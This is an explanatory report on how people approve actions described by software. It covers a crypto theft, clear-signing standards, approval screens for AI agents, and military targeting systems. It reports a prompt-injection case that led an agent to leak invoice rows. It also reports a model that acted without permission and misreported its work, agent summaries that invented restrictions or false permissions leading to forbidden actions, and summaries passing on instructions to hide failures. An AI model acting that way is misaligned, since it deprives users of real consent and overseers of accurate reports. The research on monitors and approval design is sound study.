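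Extra signers help if some of them check a source other than the shared display, as members of the Birmingham panel could have done for the West Ham match. But one signer with the tools and time to catch 90% of substitutions is as effective as 22 signers who each have an independent 10% chance of catching one. If that other source shows only unreadable code, each signer's chance falls towards zero and adding signers hardly helps.

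The theft is a poorer guide to AI-written summaries. Attackers falsified this display, and no language model wrote it, so the case provides no evidence about how often a model misdescribes a request or whether approvers would notice. The display also contained a false statement, whereas the AI summaries in the experiments often went wrong by leaving things out. The effect of several people depending on one description still applies to AI-written summaries, because it is the same whether the description is wrong by malice or by accident.

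An approver who reads AI summaries is in a harder position than Bybit's executives were, for two reasons. First, the thieves had to break into a supplier before they could control what the signers read, while a ministry that runs its own summariser has that control from the start. Second, a transaction is short and exact, so software can compare two copies of it character by character, but no such comparison can establish that one page fairly represents a 300-page file.

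### What you see is what you sign

In 1998, long before the theft, the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed the missing guarantee under the phrase "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the content a person views before signing should be the content the signature covers. On paper, a person normally reads and signs the same sheet. A digital signature is valid for one exact string of code, but the mathematics doesn't connect that string to what appears on a screen, which other software has to produce.

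European payment law contains a version of the principle. Article 5 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires that a person making an electronic payment be shown the amount and the payee. *Intent-Bound Authorization* describes dynamic linking, under which the code that authorises the payment must be specific to that amount and payee and becomes invalid if either changes. If a tenant approves €900 to her landlord and a thief swaps in his own account number, the code no longer works.

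Bybit already had a stricter form of the linking, since its signatures covered every character of the transaction, but it lacked an accurate display. If the page had shown the real amount and payee, the executives would have seen that they were sending a zero amount to an address they did not know, which would have looked odd during a large scheduled transfer.

Even so, a form that shows only the amount and payee leaves out the most important fact about a command like the one at Bybit, which is that it changes who controls the account. *Intent-Bound Authorization* therefore proposes that signers work separately and approve the decoded effects of the exact code, whatever they are. It would also require a separate governance process for such operations, so that approval of an ordinary withdrawal could never authorise a change to the wallet itself.

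### Readable descriptions and the people who write them

In May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, launched a broader remedy with wallet developers and security firms. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, announced it as an attempt to end blind signing, with the goal "What You See Is What You Sign". It is based on a draft standard that Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) first proposed in *ERC-7730*.

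Under the standard, someone writes a small file for each smart contract, explaining what its commands mean. For a simple payment, the file contains a template such as "Send {value} to {to}". When a request arrives, the wallet checks that the file belongs to the contract, then fills in the template with the amount and recipient from the transaction. The person signing therefore sees the transaction's real values in wording chosen by the file's author. Researchers have since tested a similar idea for AI agents, with descriptions built from the agent's actual command.

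Readable descriptions seem to help. Qin and Duan showed wallet users six simulated requests, either on a standard screen or on one that added a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label. On the standard screen, 36.5% signed a request that would have given another party unlimited access to a token in their wallet, compared with 9.8% on the new one. For a phishing request, the shares were 32.7% and 17.7%. Users of the new screen also signed an ordinary token swap less often (51.0% compared with 73.1%), which the researchers had classed as medium risk.

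Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51. Participants mentioned the coloured labels more than anything else, so the wording may explain only part of the effect. No participant had money at stake. The more important limitation for this report is that the explanations were honest, since the researchers' own software produced them. One participant noted the risk: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

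Castillo and colleagues expect an application's developers to write its file, because those developers know best what its commands do. This means the requester often writes the description. Ledger's *EIP-7730*, the post that first proposed the format, presented this as an advantage that would let contract developers "define & control" how their users interact with a contract. Most developers have no reason to mislead their customers, but a dishonest one gains a power he lacked when customers saw raw code, because people who would have hesitated over a meaningless string will trust a sentence.

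The standard's security section warns that malicious actors could use the formatting to make unsafe transactions appear harmless. A file might point to a worthless token named USDT, after the widely used coin worth about a dollar, so that the wallet appears to show a payment in the real coin. The format also lets an author control which fields are visible, so a description could omit a crucial field even if every field it displayed was accurate.

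The remedy for this is review. According to *ERC-8176*, a proposed addition, wallets had no way to find out who had reviewed and approved a file. The proposal would let auditors or wallet companies sign a statement that a given file is correct. Sourcify, a project that contributes to the effort, says the Foundation hosts the files in a registry that anyone may copy, while independent reviewers vouch for them. A later proposal, *ERC-8283*, would let anyone add a file to a registry on the ledger itself and rely entirely on reviewers to establish which files can be trusted. Each wallet company chooses which reviewers to trust, because the Clear Signing initiative does not want to impose one policy on every wallet.

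The signer then depends on the reviewer her wallet trusts, and ultimately on the company that chose that reviewer for her. Using a reviewer is better than leaving the job to the requester alone, because a reviewer has a reputation to lose and no stake in the particular transaction. How well this works depends on whether reviewers have the time and motive to test thousands of files for misleading cases, and nobody has yet published figures on how many bad files they catch.

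Withdrawing a bad file can leave signers without a warning. In the discussion thread *EIP-7730*, one participant argued that a wallet could refuse to display a description that no trusted reviewer supports. Another replied that the wallet should also have a separate state for files removed as malicious. Without it, a signer sees the same screen for a contract that reviewers have found to be dangerous as for one that nobody has described yet. If she often sees undescribed contracts, she will probably approve the dangerous one too.

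The standard's efficiency also has a drawback. Castillo and colleagues want a developer to write each file once and have it work in most wallets, so three signers using three different brands of wallet would still read the same words. They might rely on different reviewers, which is a real improvement on Bybit's position, but a misleading phrase that got past those reviewers would reach all three signers.

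The standard would probably have helped at Bybit, but it would not have guaranteed that the signers caught the theft. The executives' command to their own wallet contained a second command to the attackers' contract. The outer command could have had a description, but no honest reviewer would have vouched for a description of the attackers' contract. The standard allows the wallet to display a fingerprint of the inner command instead, so the signers would have read a clear sentence with an unreadable string inside it. The string ought to have stopped them, if they knew that routine transfers never contain one.

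Signers can also check a transaction with tools separate from the wallet's own page, and Cyfrin Updraft's course teaches several. Some are decoders, which translate the code into named commands. Decoders can mislead too, because the attackers had labelled part of their command as an ordinary token transfer, and Cyfrin Updraft notes that a decoder might have reported it as one. In fact, the contract that received the command was not a standard token, and its code used the address listed as the recipient to replace the program controlling the wallet. The warning sign was the type of command, which let the attackers' code change the wallet's own settings. Decoder designers must decide how prominently to display the command type.

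Other tools calculate a transaction's fingerprint, which a signer can compare with the one on her device. This method doesn't rely on a written description that someone could slant. If she gives the tool the transfer she intends to make and the fingerprints differ, something has changed the transaction. The tool doesn't explain what has changed, and she has to know beforehand exactly what she means to approve. Bybit's executives knew this, because they were making a scheduled transfer to an address they recognised.

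## Approval screens for AI agents: the November 2026 interface study

Bybit's attackers had to take over a supplier's web page before they could mislead the people who signed. An AI agent often has that kind of control from the start, because it writes its own permission requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content and layout of such requests matter. Their experiment, published in November, is closer to a real approval than the studies of crash videos and product reviews, because participants had to allow or refuse specific actions.

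### How an agent asks

To send an email or delete a file, a language model must produce a command for an ordinary program to run. The command names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as a recipient and an attachment. The program returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Developers build approval into this cycle by making the program pause at certain kinds of command, show the user a prompt, and wait for her to allow or refuse.

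The agent can write the approval prompt, or separate software can generate it from the actual command. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder called "2024 contracts". An agent-written prompt might read "Clear out old files to free up space", while a command-built prompt would read "Delete folder: 2024 contracts, 312 files". The agent's sentence may be true, but it omits the folder's name, the one fact that would make the user refuse. Software that copies the name from the command will include it unless the software is badly designed, and the model cannot change the text. The European payment rule applies a similar idea to the amount and the payee.

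*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers, with no human participants. The models caught 98% of unwanted actions when software had built the description from the command, compared with 30% when the agent had written it.

Building approval prompts from the commands themselves doesn't reduce the number of prompts, and an agent may issue hundreds of commands in an afternoon. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, commercial products tend to avoid constant requests by using AI guardrails, in which a model judges whether a command is acceptable. Users cannot always control these guardrails.

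### Why the agent's own account may be wrong

In September 2026 OpenAI gave a reason to doubt what agents report about themselves. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

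Both faults undermine approval. A model that doesn't ask gives the approver no chance to refuse, and one that misreports its work may lead her to consent on a false premise, because a request often depends on what the agent claims to have done already. For example, if an agent says it has backed up a database and asks to delete the original, the request is reasonable only if the backup exists.

The press reports give no rates, and they cover the model's accounts of its work in general without treating requests for permission separately. Users never received this model, but OpenAI measured its dishonesty as an increase over its predecessor, which was already reaching customers, and nothing in the reports suggests that the predecessor's rate was zero. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Training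 an agent to stop and ask less often may therefore make it finish more work but check with its user too rarely.

Agents also misreport by mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. One participant had it order a pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed the log, but the basket contained two.

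### A permitted email with a forbidden attachment

Even an accurate description of a command can fail to alert the user, because the danger may lie in earlier steps. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, an agent is reconciling a user's supplier invoices, and she wants an outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". Planted instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, she chose the auditor herself, and the file has an ordinary name, so a prompt listing the exact tool, file and recipient would give her no reason to refuse.

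Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, meaning one that a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request with earlier events. A reviewer can see a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, in the command itself. Researchers can use this distinction to test Huang's complaint about 47 green lights.

Their remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, starts with a monitor, a program that records every command the agent issues and what each one did. The monitor never reads the agent's own account. It gives each new file the history of everything that went into it:

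ancestry(report.csv) ⊇ ancestry(invoice rows) ∪ ancestry(other inputs)

The symbol ⊇ means the left side contains at least everything on the right. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps the link to the invoice rows even if the agent read them and copied nothing. Before a command with outside consequences runs, the monitor works out the command's combined effect given this history and compares it with the user's instructions. It then returns "allowed", "violation", or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

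The approver does not see that verdict. Her screen shows her original instruction word for word, along with the tool, file and recipient from the recorded command. A statement directly above the buttons describes the combined effect. It begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the command would send that file to the auditor. She can open the recorded events behind the statement and decide for herself whether the effect breaks her instruction.

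The statement is less conclusive than it sounds. A file of genuine totals also comes from the raw rows, so a similar sentence could appear above a harmless request. To tell the difference, the approver has to look at the event that produced the file and see whether the agent added the rows or copied them, so the design needs the link to the events.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from email, shared documents and purchasing, and some followed as many as 12 earlier steps.

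| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | A brief account of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | The description and the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The exact details, the user's original instruction, and every event in order of time | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
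| Linked consequences | The same facts as the full log, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with the short description approved 66 of the 120 unsafe requests they saw. They also approved 110 of the 120 harmless ones, so they were not guessing, but the description gave them little help in telling the two apart. Volunteers shown linked consequences approved 29 unsafe requests. About three-quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the rest came with the reorganisation.

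The full log screen added the user's original instruction as well as the history, so either could explain the improvement over exact arguments. Some volunteers may have refused more often because they could see the words "summary totals only" on the screen. In ordinary use the approver is often the person who gave the instruction. If she remembers it, the short description may be less dangerous than the 55% suggests. If she gave it two hours ago and has been doing something else since, the study's figure may be about right. A fifth screen with the instruction and no log would have shown how much the instruction helps by itself, and it would be easy to build.

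Better information also made people more cautious about good requests. Wrong refusals rose from 10 of 120 with the short description to 17 of 120 with linked consequences, and the typical decision took twice as long. Volunteers rated the full log and the linked screen as much more demanding than the short description. These drawbacks seem small in the experiment, where half the requests were unsafe, but they would matter more in an office where unsafe requests are rare.

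If 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and approvers behave as the volunteers did, they will let through five or six of the unsafe requests with the short description and two or three with the linked screen. They will also refuse about 83 of the 990 harmless requests with the short description and about 140 with the linked screen. The linked screen would therefore prevent about three bad actions but add nearly 60 refusals of harmless requests and more than four hours of reading. That is worthwhile if the bad actions are leaks of payroll data but not if they are misfiled calendar entries, so an organisation would do best to reserve the linked screen for its more dangerous commands.

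People approving requests in real use would probably behave differently from the volunteers, who had been told to review requests, saw an unsafe one half the time on average, and had nothing to lose. People who approve harmless requests all day get used to approving, and Hossain and colleagues expect this habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. They recommend varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies.

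### Does the linked statement beat the log?

The comparison between the full log and linked consequences has the weakest evidence, but it is the most interesting part of the design because both screens contained the same facts. Any difference must come from how the screens organised them.

After adjusting for the type of task, its length and differences between people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that linked consequences cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point increase, so it includes no effect. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a nine in ten chance that the linked screen helps. That may be enough for a designer choosing between two screens that cost the same, but it is too weak to support a rule requiring agents to use the linked screen. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance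 and call it exploratory. A study would need roughly four times as many decisions on each screen to detect an eight-point difference reliably, and more to account for each person making several decisions.

The evidence for a time saving is slightly stronger. Linked consequences saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, and the interval just excludes zero. Volunteers also answered more questions about the request correctly (81.7% compared with 76.7%), though this difference could be due to chance.

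Linked consequences did not reduce approvals of violations that depended on a chain of several files, where the agent copied restricted material into one document, used that to make another, and asked to send the last. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with linked consequences. The groups are small, but Hossain and colleagues accept that a single statement may be too compressed for long chains and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Approvers most need help with these cases because they are least likely to reconstruct the chain themselves.

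### Violations that never reach the screen

In the experiment with volunteers, every statement of consequences was correct. A deployed monitor has to find the consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately on 120 requests that broke the user's restrictions. It identified 107 violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven, a failure rate of about 11% if the unknowns are included. An "unknown" can appear on the approver's screen as a gap in the evidence, or lead the software to block the command. But when the monitor misses a violation, the approver sees what looks like an ordinary request.

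By a rough calculation, the rate of unsafe approvals would rise from 24% to about 28% if approvers accepted requests like the seven misses as readily as harmless ones and handled the rest as the volunteers did. That would remove almost half of the linked screen's advantage over the log.

The monitor does worse with incomplete records, and many real tools don't report everything they do. When the researchers withheld part of the records, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. In a separate test without its stored history, the monitor had to judge one command at a time and caught only 16 of the 80.

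Despite these failures, the monitor did better than the people. Set to block both violations and unknowns, it would have stopped 113 of 120 unsafe requests and seven of 120 harmless ones. Volunteers with linked consequences stopped 91 of 120 unsafe requests and refused 17 harmless ones. The two tests used different requests, and the monitor had the advantage of complete records and explicit restrictions. Even so, the figures raise the question of what the person contributes. Hossain and colleagues propose that software block whatever it can decide and send the uncertain cases to a person, with the missing evidence clearly marked.

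This arrangement would save approvers a lot of reading, but it would move much of their power to whoever sets the monitor's rules. If an organisation required three signatures, the signers would see only the requests the monitor found doubtful, all described by the same software. The signatures would give no protection against the seven misses, because nobody would be looking at them with suspicion. Protection would have to come from testing the monitor against known violations, as Hossain and colleagues did, and repeating the test whenever the agent gets new tools.

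### Confidence and noticing

Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect statement of consequences could produce the excessive trust in automation that their design is meant to counter. They did not test this, but two earlier studies they cite, both from 2026, give some idea of what might happen.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants had the agent compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

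The researchers then tried several ways of summarising what the agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time if they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time if they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap is only suggestive, but the participants' explanations also suggest that flowcharts were less helpful. Those who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart gives that impression because it leaves out how well the agent carried out each step.

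The third study compared the agent's full record alone with the same record next to an improved checklist, with links between the two. With the checklist, participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, which is no meaningful difference in a study this size. When participants missed an error, however, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero, so its true size is uncertain.

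The extra confidence may come from how the researchers made the checklists. They wrote each one by hand but followed the agent's record even where it was false, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. One participant said the tick made the system look "100% confident".

Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that volunteers using linked consequences were better calibrated than those using the log, meaning that their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The two results are compatible if a convincing display raises confidence whether or not its contents are accurate, and that confidence is deserved only when they are. Their display drew on a monitor that never reads the agent's account, and in the experiment it was always right. Their proposed next study, with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements, would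 test this directly.

In both studies, participants knew that their job was to judge the agent's work. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead tested people who were trying to get something done. Its 303 paid participants worked with agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report. The researchers had tampered with the agents or their materials so that the results would mislead, and afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

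With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of participants reported something odd or were unsure. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious. Only 2.7% correctly explained what had gone wrong, although about three-quarters had said beforehand that they felt confident they could spot problems with AI. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious of the nine, but only 7.3% noticed anything wrong with it.

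These percentages cannot be compared directly with the approval study, because Li and colleagues did not ask anyone to approve or refuse an action. But most of their participants did not notice when the agent's account didn't fit what they saw, and three-quarters of those interrupted by an alert still reported nothing unusual. This counts against a common argument for agent-written prompts, that users will notice such mismatches. An approver therefore needs evidence that she can check quickly at the moment of decision, since she is unlikely to go looking for it.

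### Rules that nobody set

All these screens work only if the agent asks for approval. Whether it asks can depend on another summary, which the approver normally never reads. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, many agents summarise the work so far, the software discards most of the history, and the agent continues from its own summary.

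*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined whether such handoff summaries state the agent's permissions correctly. The tasks were artificial office and coding jobs, each with a ledger of which actions the agent could take freely and which needed approval. Two AI readers compared the agents' summaries with the ledger. In one set of 2,138 summaries by two small models, 39 contained a restriction that nobody had set, such as requiring approval to publish a document the agent was free to publish. Another 15 claimed a permission the agent did not have.

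In one case, a person approved a folder rename at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The agent's summary recorded the approval, with a condition, but left out the withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and it renamed the folder twice. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any run.

Across 30 summaries that claimed a false permission, the same replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to seven in 120 runs. With the full history instead of a summary, there were none. Chu combined these runs after seeing the data, and a later set of 48 runs showed a weaker effect, from 17 to 11. Two larger models took no unauthorised action in the 12 cases where their summaries contained a false permission, but 11 of those cases came from the same task. The AI readers probably undercounted errors, since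 they read only the summaries flagged by a simple program and found fewer errors than the human checkers did.

False permissions are the more dangerous error because the agent may act without showing anyone a prompt, as in Huang's case of the deleted emails. Invented restrictions create needless prompts, and people who see many of them learn to click through.

Chu reduced the invented restrictions by replacing a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one that limited the requirement to actions for which the rules or the user's request demanded approval. The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% in the first test, and from 1.8% to 0.3% in a second test on new tasks. In the first test, the number of episodes with needless approval requests also fell, from 278 to 112 out of 1,920, while requests for approvals that the ledger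 required hardly changed. The new sentence was safe because every requirement in these tasks was written down. In an organisation where some rules exist only as custom, it could stop the agent from asking when it should.

Chu's tasks were synthetic and had no attacker, but developers have seen related problems in their own systems. Chu cites OpenAI reports of handoff summaries, written during training, in which a model passed along instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading lowered the rate in later training.

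Chu also tested the obvious safeguard of attaching the true permissions to the agent's summary. In runs where Chu had planted a false approval, the agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142. Adding the correct permissions below the summary reduced this to 42, while replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to one. For these models, at least, adding a correct record did much less good than removing the false sentence.

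## AI-prepared target recommendations and the officers who approve them

Volunteers in the interface study took a median of 16 seconds to judge a short description of an AI agent's request, and their mistakes had no consequences. Israeli intelligence officers have described spending about 20 seconds on each person software had marked for an air strike in Gaza. Armies use such software because they collect far more intelligence than people can read, and they answer critics by pointing out that an officer approves every strike. What the officer knows about the target depends on the people who built the software and the records they connected to it.

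Israel's Lavender system rated people. The Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran, shows intelligence, weapons and orders on one screen. Real target files are secret, so most of the evidence about both systems comes from unnamed officers and officials, and the armies dispute some of it.

### Lavender's list

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The Guardian, whose reporters saw the officers' accounts before publication, reported in *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, built Lavender.

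The unit fed Lavender data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which features they shared, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the unit's commander describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, and its examples of such features include changing phones often and being in the same WhatsApp group as a known militant. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone rated above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained 37,000 people.

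A mark from Lavender therefore meant only that someone's rating exceeded a number that officers could change. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Broader settings brought in police officers and civil defence workers. As in the prosecutor example, whoever sets the threshold decides how many wrong cases receive the same label as the right ones. If the threshold drops between Monday and Tuesday, the mark looks the same, and an approver can't tell that it has become less reliable unless someone tells her.

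About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its list without examining the underlying intelligence. The sample was large enough, since even 300 cases would give a margin of error of three or four percentage points. But the check covered only one threshold, and lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker.

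Even at 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 people marked in error. The Guardian also reported that American and Israeli officials estimated before the war that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, which suggests that there were more errors. If Lavender had found all 30,000, the other 7,000 people on the list, or 19%, would have been outside that wing, though some may have belonged to Islamic Jihad.

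### Twenty seconds for each name

B. told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. The officers said that for junior suspects, the only required check on the person was whether he was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman marked as a target was probably a mistake. B. could quickly recognise a man by his voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

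According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male could not catch these mistakes, because the new user was male too. To find them, the officer would have had to ask how the army had connected the phone to its current user, which meant opening intelligence that the rules did not require him to read.

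The Guardian notes that the published accounts do not disclose what kinds of data the army used to train Lavender or how the program reached its conclusions. It is also unclear whether officers in B.'s position saw the rating and the features it was based on, or only a name. If they saw only a name, they could not have distinguished a man who barely passed the threshold from one with a rating of 100.

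### An estimate of five people

An officer who approves a strike on a house also needs to know who else is inside. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time finding out and put the number in the target file. Abraham's sources say that after 7 October software estimated it instead, from the residents registered before the war and the share of the neighbourhood that had since fled:

expected occupants = registered residents × (1 − share of the neighbourhood that has left)

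A house with ten registered residents in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five people. To save time, the army did not watch the house to check.

The formula might give a reasonable total for a whole district, but an officer approves a strike on one building, and families tend to flee or stay together. For a building with 30 registered residents in the same neighbourhood, the software would report 15, which would have met the limit of 15 civilian deaths that B. said applied to each junior suspect in the first week. The real number might be zero or 30, and the estimate does not show this uncertainty. The formula also could not count people who had fled there from elsewhere. One officer recalled that the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

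The estimate could also be hours old. Another officer described a case in which the target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were inside.

### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

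According to a longer explanation by the IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, an analyst must examine each proposed target independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of civilian harm. Under this procedure, a suggestion from software can't be the only basis for a target.

The army mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks in 2023. Both accounts could be largely accurate if officers under pressure ignored the directives or commanders relaxed them. But they conflict directly on whether software rated people as likely militants. A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre gives the officers some support on that point. He described a tool that compared people with known militants. "We rank the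 results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people take the final decisions. The tool had been in use since 2021, and the passages Abraham quotes do not name Lavender.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal comparison of the two accounts, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The officers also disagree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only for the first week or two of the war, but others said approval to adopt Lavender's list automatically came about two weeks in. The number of strikes that depended on a 20-second check is therefore unknown and could be much smaller than the 37,000 names suggest.

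### One screen for the whole strike

More is public about Maven because the Pentagon and the system's main contractor, the software company Palantir, have released demonstrations. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the interface. AI models that recognise objects put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone video. The user picks one, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

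Several organisations contributed to this description. Palantir built the platform, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, produced object-recognition models. In 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS reports that the interface also includes information about civilian populations. Public accounts do not show whether a commander sees an estimate of civilian deaths, or the date of the intelligence that made the place a target, before approving a strike.

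More people take part in an American strike than the demonstration suggests. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists the steps:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, and a list of places not to strike, such as schools.
3. A weapons specialist matches each target with a munition.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences.
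5. Planners and operations staff turn the result into orders.

Having several people sign off on a target gives less protection than it appears to, because the weapons specialist and the lawyer generally take the target's identity from the intelligence staff. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the lawyer will give advice that is sound only for a barracks. This is a shared-source failure, in which each person checks a different question and nobody checks the target's identity, which they all rely on.

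Maven could make this worse by leaving fewer places where a contradiction might appear. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Analysts used to compare the outputs of disconnected systems, some of them printed on paper. The work was slow, but analysts could see when two systems disagreed.

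### What the language model writes

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude later supplied Maven's language functions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, has said that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An analyst can check a detection marked with a yellow box by looking at the image under it, but checking a statement about what an enemy commander intends means repeating much of the analysis, because no single image supports it.

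Reports conflict about Claude's role in targeting in Iran. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian, cited two people familiar with the system who said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as an addition that does not itself recommend targets. In that account, it mainly helps the user work with Maven's other parts, many of which are older than any language model. Both accounts can be true if older models found the targets and Claude condensed and presented the results. The difference matters less to an approver than it may seem, since she reads the final text. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

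The effect on pace is clearer. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. One officer working around the clock would have 17 seconds for each of 5,000 targets. Many officers share the work, and the US strikes far fewer targets than that. After three weeks in Iran, it was hitting 300 to 500 a day. But the officers who sort the candidates work at the faster pace. Manson describes an army targeter who distrusted the system at first, came to trust it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each item.

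### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation, says 123 children were killed. A UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in all and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime.

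The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard military compound. By the time of the strike it had its own walls and entrances, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the database planners draw targets from. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry, and the imagery was seven years old, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts from a Los Angeles Times investigation.

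Even a summary that matched the target database perfectly would have described the school as a military site. The error was there before any summariser ran, because the 2019 note had not reached the record. This limits the usual remedy of giving approvers a link to the source record, since an officer who followed the link would have found the same error.

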